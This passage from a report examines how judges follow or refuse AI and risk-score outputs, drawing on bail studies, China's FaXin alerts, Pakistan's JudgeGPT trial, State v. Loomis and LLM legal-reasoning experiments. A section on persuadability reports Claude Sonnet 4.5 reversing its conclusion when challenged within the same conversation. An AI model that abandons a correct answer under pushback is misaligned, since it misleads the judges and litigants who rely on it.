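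Just before the vote, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow the tool's recommendation to detain. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. The tool's accuracy did not rise and fall over the same period, so the change is hard to explain as growing trust in its predictions. The extra detentions made little difference to the rates of missed court dates and new arrests.

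The comparison cannot rule out that an election would have made the judges harsher toward dangerous-looking defendants even without a tool. According to UCLA Anderson Review, Dippel and Poyker found that judges sentenced more harshly before elections only where judicial races were competitive, and in most states they were not.

A mandatory rule protects judges completely from blame, but it also takes away their power to refuse. New York's 2020 bail reform made release mandatory for nearly all misdemeanours and nonviolent felonies. Inquest reports that differences in detention between judges from different professional backgrounds then largely disappeared for most lower-level charges. In violent felony cases, where judges could still choose, former prosecutors and police officers were more likely to detain, and the article suggests that fear for their reputations reinforces this.

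### How China's similar-case systems put pressure on judges

Courts in China, where judges are not elected, can check how far a judge's decisions depart from those of colleagues. The Same Type Case Reference system retrieves comparable judgments and produces statistics on how courts decided those cases, according to Ferrari and colleagues. In 2024 the Supreme People's Court added FaXin, a national AI model with a database of 320 million entries, including judgments and other legal documents.

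Ferrari and her co-authors write that FaXin sends an alert for supervisory review whenever a judge's decision differs from the AI recommendation. They add that the system timestamps every action and ties it to the judge's performance review. If so, refusing an output could count against the judge. But both claims come from an unpublished manuscript by other scholars, and official texts confirm only part of the account.

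The Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the main official text, gives judges the right to stop using AI but also encourages deviation warnings. Article 10 lists these warnings under court management, beside tools for inspecting irregularities and preventing corruption. It does not mention performance reviews or require every departure to go to a supervisor.

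Article 5 allows AI results to be used as a reference in supervising judges as well as in deciding cases, and it makes the decision-maker ultimately accountable. A Chinese judge who follows a wrong recommendation therefore has no formal protection for having followed it. But refusing a recommendation may trigger an alert, while agreeing attracts no attention, so agreeing is safer for a judge who is unsure.

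The case for the alerts is reasonable, because a sentence far outside the normal range may be a sign of bribery, prejudice or a mistake, and defendants in similar cases have a fair claim to similar treatment. If supervisors read the judge's reasons and often agreed with them, an alert would do little more than prompt a second look. However, the software detects unusual sentences, only some of which are mistakes. The judge may have departed from earlier cases because of a fact that none of them contained.

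The comparison can also become circular because, as Ferrari and colleagues point out, AI-influenced decisions later become training data. If 80 of 100 similar thefts led to a six-month sentence, and the next 100 judges all impose six months to avoid an alert, the share rises to 90 percent. A judge who thinks six months is too harsh then looks more unusual, though nobody has reconsidered the sentence. Courts have also not published all their judgments, so the database may leave out cases that would have supported the judge.

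Neither source compares judges who receive the alerts with judges who do not, so how strongly the alerts affect rulings is unknown. Actual use may also fall short of what officials intend. Ferrari and her co-authors cite studies of System 206, a separate criminal justice tool in Shanghai, which found uneven benefits and use concentrated in simple, high-volume cases. Still, Kentucky's judges changed their decisions even though refusing took only a few words and set off no alert, so it would be surprising if a link to performance reviews had no effect.

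Judges also need to understand a tool well enough to explain to a supervisor why it is wrong. Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government describes AI training in China's criminal justice system as "not mandatory or systematic". Caixin Global's *China's Top Court Draws Red Line on AI in Courtrooms* (2026) reports that Li Bin, a senior partner at a Beijing law firm, wants detailed guidelines on judges' use of AI. Li also warns judges to review case details personally instead of relying only on AI summaries.

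### Training 1,559 judges in Pakistan

Even a judge who does not fear blame may lack the time or skill to check an AI output. Pakistan has fewer than 2 judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union. Judges who took part in a recent study there decided an average of 115 cases a month and spent 16.2 hours a week on legal research and writing judgments, or roughly 37 minutes per case.

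*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports the trial, which tested JudgeGPT, a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 models and connected to 128,292 Pakistani judicial opinions and 943 statutes. (It is unrelated to the systems that Ferrari and colleagues describe in their article of the same name.) When a judge asks a question, the software finds the ten most relevant passages, gives them to the model, and cites them in footnotes that the judge can open.

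The researchers randomly divided 1,559 trial judges from 118 district courts into three groups. The table shows average use per judge 40 weeks after the judges received access.

| Training | Access to JudgeGPT | Judges | Logins | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to use JudgeGPT in judicial work | Yes | 1,197 | Nearly 60 | More than 200 |
| General course on technology and law | Yes | 180 | About 20 | Fewer than 50 |
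| General course on technology and law | No | 182 | None | None |

Training on the tool itself raised use about fourfold. The training consisted of six 90-minute online lectures over three weeks, with practical assignments and a final project. Instructors showed judges examples of helpful and problematic answers, warned them about invented citations, and had them practise checking answers against the sources. The lectures ran from 7:30 to 9 in the evening, so judges attended in their own time.

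The training also led judges to use JudgeGPT more for improving text and summarising documents, and less for open-ended legal questions. Mehmood and colleagues regard editing and summarising as bounded tasks, in which the software works on material the judge supplies. Open-ended questions are riskier because a model may invent an answer, and checking it can mean researching the law from scratch.

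This was probably an improvement, though the two bounded tasks are not equally safe. A judge who wrote a paragraph can easily tell whether the software has changed its meaning, but cannot as easily tell what a summary has left out.

Judges also went beyond bounded tasks. In about a fifth of all prompts, they handed over what the researchers call substantive work, such as assessing the right decision, producing the reasoning, or writing an order with little input of their own. In nearly 60 percent, they asked for information about law, procedure or legal concepts. In the remaining fifth, they had apparently settled the result and wanted help putting it into words.

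### More cases resolved, but no test of refusal

Districts with a larger share of trained judges resolved more cases. Pakistan publishes figures by district, not by individual judge, so the researchers compared districts by the share of judges who had received JudgeGPT and the specific training in March 2024. The median share, about 20 percent, corresponded to about 1,848 more resolved cases a year than in a district with no such judges, or 6.3 percent of the average district's total.

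This is a large effect for such modest use. If the trained judges handled an average share of cases and produced the whole gain themselves, each would have had to resolve over 30 percent more cases, yet judges with the specific training logged in only about three times a fortnight. They may have used each session very productively, or colleagues may have benefited too. The figure is less certain than the effect on use, which the researchers measured for each judge. It also combines the effects of the tool and the training, because the researchers could not yet separately estimate the effect for judges who had the tool without the specific training.

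Mehmood and colleagues checked whether speed had reduced quality. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell by less than 1 percent of the average rate for a typical difference in exposure between districts. The researchers also had a language model compare opinions by the same judge from before and after the training period. The model chose the later opinion in about 59 percent of comparisons for judges with the specific training, and in 42 percent for the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers who checked a sample agreed with the model's choice about 71 percent of the time.

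Neither appeals nor the quality of the writing shows whether judges refuse wrong AI outputs. A party who loses because the judge accepted a false statement of law may not notice the mistake or may be unable to afford an appeal. Other parties appeal against correct rulings. The appeals in the data were also too recent to show how many succeeded. A judge can write a clear, well-organised opinion that reaches a wrong answer, and a language model that helped with the draft would tend to make it clearer. The judges chose and submitted these opinions as part of their course, so the opinions may not represent their ordinary work.

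The researchers could not measure refusal without knowing which of JudgeGPT's answers were wrong and what each judge did with them. The chat logs record what judges asked, but the researchers did not score the answers or trace their use in the rulings. Judges with the specific training may have become better at rejecting errors, as their instructors intended, but they also used the tool four times as much, which gave them many more errors to catch.

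### What a court can arrange

A court can first give judges protected time to review outputs. If a Pakistani judge received an AI draft in each of 115 monthly cases and spent 15 minutes checking each one, the checking would take almost 29 hours a month. A tool that saved less than 15 minutes of other work per case would then add to the judge's workload. Neither the Kentucky study nor the Pakistan trial varied how long judges had, so neither shows how many minutes are enough. The argument for protected time relies mainly on this kind of arithmetic and on workloads like the four-minute reviews in Los Angeles.

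Courts will be tempted to use the time AI saves to decide more cases rather than check its outputs more carefully. Mehmood and colleagues estimate that JudgeGPT saves about $38.50 for every dollar spent, because a court without it would have to appoint more judges to resolve the same number of cases. That saving exists only if judges use the time this way. A court that wants better checking has to give up some of the saving, preferably by setting caseload targets that count reviewing AI outputs as work.

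Removing penalties for refusal has more evidence behind it, though only indirect evidence. The findings from Kentucky and from judicial elections suggest that judges respond to the consequences of a decision as well as its merits. A court could keep individual override counts out of performance reviews and promotion decisions. If it uses deviation alerts, it could send them to the judge before the ruling to prompt a second look, rather than to a supervisor afterwards. It could still study refusals as a group to find faults in the tool, and leave individual errors to the appeal courts. The studies did not test any of these measures, so their effects on judges are a reasonable guess.

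A court can also choose which recommendations its tool makes. Kentucky's law recommended leniency below a cutoff and made no recommendation above it, so no judge there had to release somebody against official advice to detain. When a tool does recommend detention, a judge who wants to release the defendant has to go against that advice. Courts that want to keep judges free to release could show a high risk score without a recommendation, although a score labelled "high" will still put some of the same pressure on the judge.

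Making it easier for judges to refuse an algorithm's output will not always improve their decisions. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* summarises bail research in which only a small fraction of judges outperformed the algorithm. Protecting judges from penalties for refusing helps that small group use what they know, but it also makes it easier for other judges to refuse wrongly.

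Judges also need to be able to work without the tool. A right to switch off the software is of little use if the court has abolished its research staff, stopped maintaining the ordinary case database, or set deadlines that judges can meet only with AI drafts. Courts can support work with and without the software at the same time. Judges in the control group in Pakistan went on deciding cases without JudgeGPT, and in Dane County the judge decided half of the trial's cases without seeing a recommendation. But these trials were temporary, and the courts had not yet reorganised around the software. If Pakistan appointed fewer judges because JudgeGPT had raised output, a judge who declined to use it would fall behind, even if the rules allowed judges to refuse it.

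The direct evidence is strongest for training. The Pakistan trial shows that a short practical course can change how much judges use a tool and what they use it for, but it does not show that the course helps them recognise a wrong answer. A course aimed at refusal would have judges find real errors from their court's own tool under their normal time limits. Examples include a precedent summarised as the opposite of its actual holding, or a summary that left out the decisive date. The exercises should also include correct outputs, because judges who practised only on mistakes might learn to reject everything.

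## Deciding whether to follow or refuse in a particular case

A judge with the time, skill and freedom to refuse an AI output still has to decide whether to refuse it in a particular case. General distrust of AI is a poor reason, because it applies equally to correct outputs. The judge needs grounds that distinguish wrong outputs from correct ones, and a short series of questions can help the judge find them.

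### Questions to ask, in order

| Question | Usual response if the answer is bad |
|---|---|
| Are the inputs right? | Correct them and run the tool again, or disregard the output |
| Was the tool built for this kind of case? | Disregard the output or discount it heavily |
| Does the output answer the legal question? | Use it only for the part it answers |
| Does it use a factor the law forbids? | Disregard it |
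| Can the judge verify its claims? | Disregard the claims that fail or cannot be checked |
| Does it leave out a relevant fact? | Adjust it, and override the recommendation if the adjustment changes the result |

The order of the questions matters because a bad answer to an early one can end the inquiry. If the score belongs to someone else, a judge has no reason to adjust it for a missing fact.

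Wrong inputs are probably more common than judges expect. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied about 22,000 bail rulings by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. For each magistrate, they built every simple decision tree that predicted the rulings well, then looked for rulings that none of the trees got right. These made up between 2 and 33 percent of a magistrate's cases. The researchers read the records for a sample of them, and every one involved a data-entry or form error, charges from outside the county that the data did not include, or details particular to the case. The study did not test a risk score, so it cannot show how often scores are wrong. But a score calculated from the same records would have the same gaps, and a judge can find many of them by asking the lawyers whether the listed record is correct and complete.

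A tool can be wrong for a case even when its inputs are accurate. Virginia designed its worksheet for people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences, so a low score would mean little for someone convicted of robbery. Language models have a similar weakness. Suttle and Lillis (2026) note in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* that the models appear to know US law better than the law of other English-speaking countries, presumably because they train on more of it. An Irish judge should therefore trust a model's unaided answer about Irish law less than an American judge would trust one about US law.

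Judges can easily skip the third question when a recommendation looks like a complete answer. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) describes a large mid-Atlantic city whose pretrial tool gives one score for missing court and another for a new arrest. Only the top new-arrest score produces a recommendation to detain. The tool can therefore recommend releasing a defendant with the worst possible score for missing court, so a judge worried about flight has to check that score. The law there also allows detention when no conditions of release could reasonably keep the public safe. A predicted risk of arrest does not show whether drug treatment or an order to stay away from the victim would be enough.

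A judge looking for a forbidden factor needs a list of what the tool counts and has to separate what the law prohibits from what merely seems unfair. In *State v. Loomis*, the defendant objected that his score took account of his sex. Wisconsin's Supreme Court rejected the objection, partly because including sex made the score more accurate. Where the law does prohibit a factor, subtracting its points will not repair the score. If Virginia had banned the use of age, a judge could not have just subtracted the 13 points for being under 30, because the designers had set the other weights with age in the model and nobody had tested the total without it.

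Verifying a claim means checking it against something outside the tool, such as the court file or the text of a cited case. Whether the conclusion follows from the reasons is also worth checking. Suttle and Lillis noticed that the models they tested occasionally named a winner who did not match their reasoning. In the war crimes experiment that *Judge AI* repeated with a language model, 3 of the 31 human judges did the same, voting to reverse a conviction after giving reasons for upholding it.

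### Adjusting a score for a missing fact

Suppose a tool puts a defendant's risk of missing court at 30 percent. His sister tells the judge that she will drive him to every hearing, and the court confirms that she has a car and the time. The tool has no information about lifts to court.

How far this should lower the risk depends on how common such an arrangement is among people who miss court and among people who attend. With invented numbers, 100 defendants with the same score might divide like this:

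| | Would miss court | Would attend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a confirmed lift | 6 | 42 | 48 |
| Has no confirmed lift | 24 | 28 | 52 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

A lift is a third as common among those who would miss court (6 of 30, or 20 percent) as among those who would attend (42 of 70, or 60 percent). The calculation is easiest with odds, which compare the number who fail with the number who do not. A 30 percent risk is odds of 3 to 7, and the judge multiplies them by one third:

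new odds = 3/7 × 1/3 = 1/7

Odds of 1 to 7 mean that one in eight people would miss court, a risk of 12.5 percent. The table shows the same risk, since 6 of the 48 people with a lift would miss court. If the tool recommended detention because of the 30 percent risk, the judge now has a specific reason to override it.

The table also shows that 24 of the 52 people without a lift would miss court, a risk of 46 percent. To be consistent, a judge who lowers the risk estimate for defendants with a lift must also raise it for those without one. A judge who only lowers estimates will underestimate the risk across the whole group.

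In a real court, nobody is likely to have measured how common lifts are in each group, so the ratio of one third would be the judge's guess. If the true ratio were two thirds, the odds would be 2 to 7 and the risk 22 percent. The calculation is still useful because it makes the judge ask how many people with the same fact in their favour fail to return anyway. If people who later abscond apologise in court just as often as people who return, the ratio for an apology is one and the risk stays at 30 percent, however moving the apology is.

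### Counting the same fact twice

The adjustment is valid only if the score does not already include the fact. Suppose the fact is that the defendant has never missed a hearing, and the tool counts missed hearings. Suppose also that a clean record, like the lift, is a third as common among people who fail to appear as among those who appear. Without the clean record, this defendant's odds of failing to appear would have been 9 to 7, a risk of 56 percent. The tool has already multiplied those odds by one third to reach 3 to 7, so adjusting the score again would count the clean record twice.

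If the judge multiplies the odds by one third again, the estimate falls to 12.5 percent while the true risk remains 30 percent. Among 100 such defendants, the judge would expect 12 or 13 to miss court, but 30 would. The mistake is harder to notice when the same fact is worded differently, for example in a letter from a former lawyer who remembers that the man always turned up on time.

Many facts partly overlap with what the score counts. A police officer's view that a defendant is unreliable may rest mostly on old arrests that the tool has already counted. The right comparison is therefore between people with the same score, and among them the officer's opinion may add very little information.

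Judges in the mid-Atlantic city seem to have made this kind of mistake. The tool already counted whether a defendant was on probation or parole, but among defendants with the same detailed score, judges were about 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release those on probation or parole. Giving a factor extra weight may be justified, because a simple points table may give it too little. But when Angelova and colleagues built a model that used the tool's inputs as the judges usually did, its decisions led to slightly more misconduct than the tool's.

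### How well judges chose their overrides

The same study gives the best available evidence on whether overrides improve predictions. It covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges heard between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges could override the tool for any reason, and did so in 12 percent of the cases where it recommended release and 54 percent of those where it recommended detention.

Comparing misconduct rates directly would be unfair to lenient judges, since a judge who releases 95 percent of defendants will usually release more risky people than one who releases 75 percent. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the tool at that judge's own release rate:

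difference = judge's misconduct rate − tool's misconduct rate when releasing the same share of defendants

Misconduct means missing court or being arrested again, and both rates cover only people who are released. A judge who ranks defendants exactly as the tool does gets a difference of zero, even if the judge prefers to release more of them, because only disagreement about who is risky can change the difference.

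The tool's misconduct rate can't be observed directly because judges jailed some people whom the tool would have released, which is known as the selective labels problem. The researchers got around this by using the near-random assignment of cases to judges. For all defendants with scores below a given cutoff, they plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among those released. Some judges released almost the whole group, so the researchers could extend the trend to a release rate of 100 percent and estimate the misconduct rate if everyone below the cutoff had been released, as the tool would have done. They repeated this for a range of cutoffs.

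The misconduct rate among people the judges released was on average 2.4 percentage points higher than the tool's, an increase of about 15 percent, with a standard error of 0.5. An estimated 90 percent of judges did worse than the tool and 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent did no better than if they had released the same number of people at random, although the true share could be anywhere from about 40 percent to nearly all.

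Releasing everybody, or any share of defendants chosen by lottery, would have produced an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7 percent. The defendants judges actually released had a higher rate, 15.9 percent. Since judges released 83 percent of defendants, these figures imply that the people they detained would have had a rate of only about 9 percent if released. This calculation is rough and has a wide margin of error, but it suggests that judges detained many of the wrong people.

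The study evaluates each judge's decisions as a whole, so it cannot show how many individual overrides were correct (override precision). The differences between judges were not just luck, because a judge's performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second half.

### What the better judges paid attention to

The better and worse judges overrode the tool about equally often and used its inputs similarly. They differed in how they used facts the tool left out. The worse judges were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were also more willing to release people whose reports noted aggravating factors, such as a threat to the community, even though these factors did predict misconduct.

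Worse judges also let unrelated cases affect their decisions. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they released 5.6 percentage points fewer people over their next four shifts. The better judges' release rate hardly changed. One defendant's arrest gives almost no information about later defendants, so the reaction only added noise to the worse judges' decisions.

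The better judges relied less on money bail and more on conditions aimed at a particular problem. With the risk score held constant, they were 9.3 percentage points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions and 7.2 points more likely to forbid contact with someone. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and the defendant's finances, and less to race.

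These contrasts are only suggestive. The estimates for individual judges were noisy, so the "better" group included anyone whose probability of doing worse than the tool was below 90 percent. Some of its members may well have done worse. Experience, a law degree and political affiliation did not predict who was in the group, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in it.

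### Whether a general right to refuse does more harm than good

If nine in ten judges make predictions worse, giving all of them the right to refuse looks like a mistake. Angelova and colleagues estimate that following the tool at the judges' existing release rates would have prevented about 300 incidents of misconduct a year. Careful questions may not solve the problem, because the worse judges presumably thought they had good reasons too. A court also cannot easily reserve the right for the best judges, because the estimates are generally too imprecise to show reliably how any one judge performs.

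Refusal can also make the result depend on who hears the case. When Manchanda and colleagues matched similar cases in Harris County, they found that the same magistrate reached the same result 76 percent of the time, while two different magistrates agreed only about 55 percent of the time. One pair of magistrates disagreed in 94 percent of cases involving people aged 24 or younger.

One reply is that the results depend on the tool. In Dane County, the Public Safety Assessment alone did worse than the judge on unnecessary cash bail. The mid-Atlantic city had a stronger tool, which officials had developed and repeatedly updated on local defendants, and it predicted almost as well as a machine-learning model. This is a good argument against assuming that any given tool deserves deference, but it doesn't apply when a court has tested its tool and found it better than its judges.

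A second reply is that the law pursues aims a risk score does not measure. This is convincing at sentencing, as with the leniency of Virginia's judges toward young offenders. It is much weaker in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, because the law there required bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. The researchers also checked whether the judges were pursuing some other legitimate priority, such as preventing violent crime, and the results were similar. Even where several aims matter, they may justify less than they seem to. The study compared decisions at the same release rate, so its findings did not depend on how much risk each judge chose to accept. It found that the judges were poor at ranking defendants by risk, which is mainly a question of fact.

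The third reply is that each party is owed a decision on their own case. Suttle and Lillis connect this to the old principle of hearing the other side, which requires a decision-maker who might be persuaded. They distinguish two justifications for the principle. The first is that hearing everybody makes the right answer more likely, but the bail results count against this, at least for most judges in that city. The second is that fairness entitles people to a hearing, even if hearings do nothing for accuracy. If the judge has to follow the score whatever the defendant proves, the hearing can't affect the decision.

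Judges in the study generally made up their minds about bail from a written report before the hearing. The hearing itself lasted less than five minutes, the defendant appeared by video link from jail, and the prosecutor was almost never present. The judges therefore had little chance to learn the kind of fact that justifies an override. This makes the study strong evidence against overriding a good tool because of a missing phone number, but weak evidence about overrides after a proper hearing.

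Together, the replies justify keeping the power to refuse but using it narrowly. When a tool has performed well locally, a judge making a prediction should probably follow its score unless they can name a verified fact that the score omits and explain why that fact separates people who fail from people who do not. Nobody has tested whether judges who follow this rule do better, but it would exclude most of the habits that distinguished the worse judges in the study and still let judges use what the better ones noticed.

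### When the output answers a legal question

Researchers have compared language models with judges on legal questions where the experiment's design fixes the correct answer. In *Silicon Formalism*, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave models a case that 61 US federal judges had decided in 2017 and 2018. A passenger injured in a car accident had suffered $750,000 in non-economic losses, such as pain. Kansas law capped damages for such losses at $250,000, and Nebraska law did not. The judges had to decide which state's law applied.

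Half of the versions were set in a Wyoming court, which follows a firm rule and applies the law of the place where the accident happened. The others were set in a South Dakota court, which follows a looser standard and applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The experiment treated this as the state where both people lived. It also varied where the accident happened and which party seemed more sympathetic.

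| Decision-maker | Model released | Followed the law |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 92% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 90% |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 75% |
| Federal judges | | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 50% |

GPT-5 was right in all 200 runs. But a model can be consistent and wrong. GPT-4.1 always followed the South Dakota standard and never followed the Wyoming rule. It seems to have applied the law of the parties' home state regardless of what the court's own law required.

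Posner and Saran doubt that all of the judges' departures from the law were errors. Judges applied the Kansas cap less often than the law called for, by 8 percentage points under the Wyoming rule and 17 under the South Dakota standard. The judges may have thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman most of her compensation, and used the freedom that a loose standard gives them. The South Dakota cases arguably permit that. If so, the true gap between judges and models is smaller than it appears in the table.

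The earlier experiment, *Judge AI*, is weaker evidence for the models than its summary implies. GPT-4o decided an appeal against a war crimes conviction 100 times, with precedent favouring the conviction in half of the runs and reversal in the other half. It upheld the conviction in 98 percent of runs when precedent favoured the conviction, but the paper's figures imply that it also did so in about 76 percent when precedent favoured reversal. The 31 judges upheld it in roughly 65 percent of cases when precedent favoured the conviction and 86 percent when it favoured reversal, so GPT-4o, unlike the judges, responded to precedent in the right direction. However, the precedents were only persuasive, so neither GPT-4o nor the judges had to follow them.

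GPT-4o did not respond to a sympathetic defendant even when told that real judges do. Just asking such a model to consider mercy may therefore not give a judge a useful answer about whether the law leaves room for it.

### Models and persuasive advocates

In both experiments, the models read the same professionally written briefs from each side. Real litigants' lawyers vary widely in quality, and some litigants have no lawyer. Suttle and Lillis tested what happens when one side argues better. They took 15 appeals on which the original judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four language models of varying ability wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 model set-ups acted as judge.

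Each advocate was randomly assigned to a side, so a judge unaffected by the quality of argument would have ruled for each one half the time. With every model as judge, the stronger advocate won more often than that, taking between 58 and 70 percent of cases across all pairings. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63 and 91 percent of cases, or between 66 and 79 percent when the judge was one of the large commercial models, all from late 2025.

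Courts want some of this, since a judge should respond to a better argument. When Suttle and Lillis gave the advocates the points that lawyers had made in the real case, the advocates' arguments became slightly more persuasive, so legal substance had some effect. The experiment did not include human judges, whom skilled lawyers presumably sway as well, so it cannot show that models are more impressionable than people.

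The order of the arguments is harder to defend as an influence. Reversing it changed the winner in 11 to 58 percent of trials, depending on the model. The 58 percent came from a small model with its reasoning set to a minimum. The 11 percent came from Gemini 3.1 Pro and may be mostly ordinary inconsistency, since that model also departed from its usual answer in 8 to 11 percent of runs when it saw no arguments.

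These results are compatible with GPT-5's perfect score, because the car accident case had an answer that the experimenters could specify in advance, while the 15 appeals had divided experienced judges. A judge has more reason to trust a current model's answer when a clear rule applies and the model has been given the relevant authorities. On an open question, particularly if one side has a much better lawyer, the model's answer may largely reflect the quality of the briefs.

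Arguing with a chatbot is a poor way to test its answer. When Suttle and Lillis presented Claude Sonnet 4.5 with an argument against its conclusion, it changed sides in 11 to 18 percent of trials if it could not see its earlier answer, and in 55 to 66 percent if the argument came as a reply to that answer in the same conversation. GPT-5.1 did not show this pattern. A judge who objects and receives an apology and a new conclusion may have learned only that the model changes its answer when challenged.

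A better test is to start a new conversation and submit both sides' arguments again in the opposite order. If the winner changes, the judge should give the answer no weight. If it stays the same, the judge still has to read the authorities, because GPT-4.1 was just as consistent when it applied the wrong law.

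## Giving reasons, telling the parties and review on appeal

A judge who has followed or refused an AI output usually has to explain the decision. The written reasons are often the only evidence the parties and an appeal court have that the judge, rather than the tool, made the decision. This evidence is imperfect because a judge can copy a tool's result and write respectable reasons for it afterwards. Courts in the United States, Colombia and Argentina have had to decide how far to trust such reasons.

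### The risk score in *State v. Loomis*

The best-known ruling is the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two less serious charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The prosecution dropped the other three charges, but the plea agreement still allowed the judge to consider them at sentencing.

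Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that Northpointe designed to help corrections staff place, supervise and treat offenders. COMPAS rates three risks from 1 to 10: pretrial misconduct, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. Loomis scored high on all three. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender goes to prison.

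The prosecutor relied on the scores anyway, and the judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record under supervision and the risk tools. The two sentences came to eleven years, six of them in confinement.

Loomis argued that using the scores violated due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure. Northpointe treated its method as a trade secret, so he could not check how it weighed the facts about him. He also objected that the scores described a group of people instead of him, and that they took account of his sex. The Supreme Court rejected all three arguments and upheld the sentence, but limited how judges may use COMPAS.

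| A judge may use the scores to help decide | A judge may not use the scores to |
|---|---|
| Whether to divert a low-risk offender from prison | Determine whether an offender goes to prison |
| Whether supervision in the community would be safe and effective | Settle that question on the scores alone |
| The conditions of probation or supervision, and how to respond to violations | Determine how severe the sentence is |

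The first row is hard to apply. If a low score can keep one offender out of prison, an offender with a high score loses that chance, and the judge has in effect used the score to decide on prison. Virginia's judges seem to have done this when a defendant's form had no tick recommending a lighter punishment.

The court also required a written warning in every presentence report that contains COMPAS scores. Besides the limits on use, the warning must tell the judge that:

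- Northpointe has not disclosed how it weighs the factors.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders and cannot single out a high-risk individual.
- Some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- Nobody had yet completed a study validating the tool on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change.
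- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections decisions, not for sentencing.

Finally, a judge who considers the scores must explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

### Whether the warnings and reasons constrain a judge

The warnings probably do little. A judge reads that studies have "raised questions" about minority offenders, but the required text contains no error rates, so even a conscientious judge would not know whether to treat a score of 8 as a 7 or a 4. The text is also the same for every defendant, so it cannot help a judge identify which scores are wrong.

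The judge who sentenced Loomis had seen the corrections department's warning about the purpose of the scores but not the other cautions. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence partly because it concluded that the judge had given the scores little or no weight.

The duty to name independent factors prevents a judge from basing a sentence on a score alone, but a judge can satisfy it quite easily after the fact. After Loomis challenged his sentence, the trial judge held a hearing and said that the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without COMPAS. He may have been right, but nobody could test the statement, and a judge defending a sentence has an interest in believing it.

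Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS. The maximum for the two offences was seventeen and a half years. The seriousness of a crime and a long record can support many sentences within such a wide range, so they show that the judge was allowed to choose eleven years, but not that he would have done so without the scores.

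Some of the factors were also less independent than the court implied. COMPAS bases its risk scores largely on criminal history. The report on Loomis recorded twelve earlier arrests, four new charges or arrests while on probation, and at least five returns to custody while on parole. The judge cited the same kind of history as a separate reason to refuse probation, then said the high scores "reinforced" his view. If the scores were high mainly because of that history, he was counting the same facts twice. The seriousness of the crime was a more independent factor, because a forecast of reoffending does not measure it.

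Two justices who agreed with the result wanted clearer limits. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote that judges may "consider" COMPAS, meaning weigh it with other factors, but may not "rely" on it, meaning depend on it. The distinction is sensible, but a judge who relied on COMPAS could appear to comply by writing that they had only considered it.

Justice Shirley Abrahamson would have required judges to evaluate on the record the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance to the individual sentence. Such reasons are harder to add as an afterthought because the judge has to understand the tool. But the Supreme Court itself had trouble understanding COMPAS. Abrahamson recalled that the justices repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and got few answers. The court had also refused, over her dissent, to let Northpointe file a brief.

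If a judge wrote and dated a provisional sentence before opening the scores, that note would be better evidence than a statement made months later. The court would have to deliver the scores separately from the report on the defendant's background, because in Loomis's case they came attached to it.

### Chatbot text in rulings from Colombia and Argentina

When a judge uses a chatbot, the reasons for the ruling may come from the tool. Colombia's Constitutional Court dealt with such a case in *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (Corte Constitucional, 2024). A mother had sued a health insurer over fees for her autistic son's care. The appeal judge asked ChatGPT legal questions about autistic children's right to health, then copied the questions and answers into the ruling.

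The Constitutional Court found that this had not violated due process. According to *La sentenza T-323/2024*, an Italian commentary, the court specifically established that the judge had reached a decision before using ChatGPT, and concluded that the chatbot had not taken over the judicial function. The court also ordered the judiciary's governing council to circulate the ruling to every court in the country, and the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura (2024) produced a plain guide to it.

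The order of events is a reasonable test of who chose the outcome but a weaker test of whether the outcome was justified, for the same reason as with the Shenzhen judges who let a model write their reasoning. The Colombian judge at least printed the exchange, so readers of the ruling could see which passages came from ChatGPT and check them.

In Argentina, a judge revealed his use of AI by accident. In June 2025, he convicted Raúl Payalef of a robbery in Esquel, a town in the province of Chubut, and sentenced him to two and a half years in prison. The prosecution relied heavily on security footage and on an expert who had compared it with photographs of Payalef and his car. The defence objected that there were no proper records of how the police had obtained the footage, and that the expert's report was dated later than the day set for the examination. The judge rejected these objections,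 and just above that part of the ruling he had left in the line: "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste".

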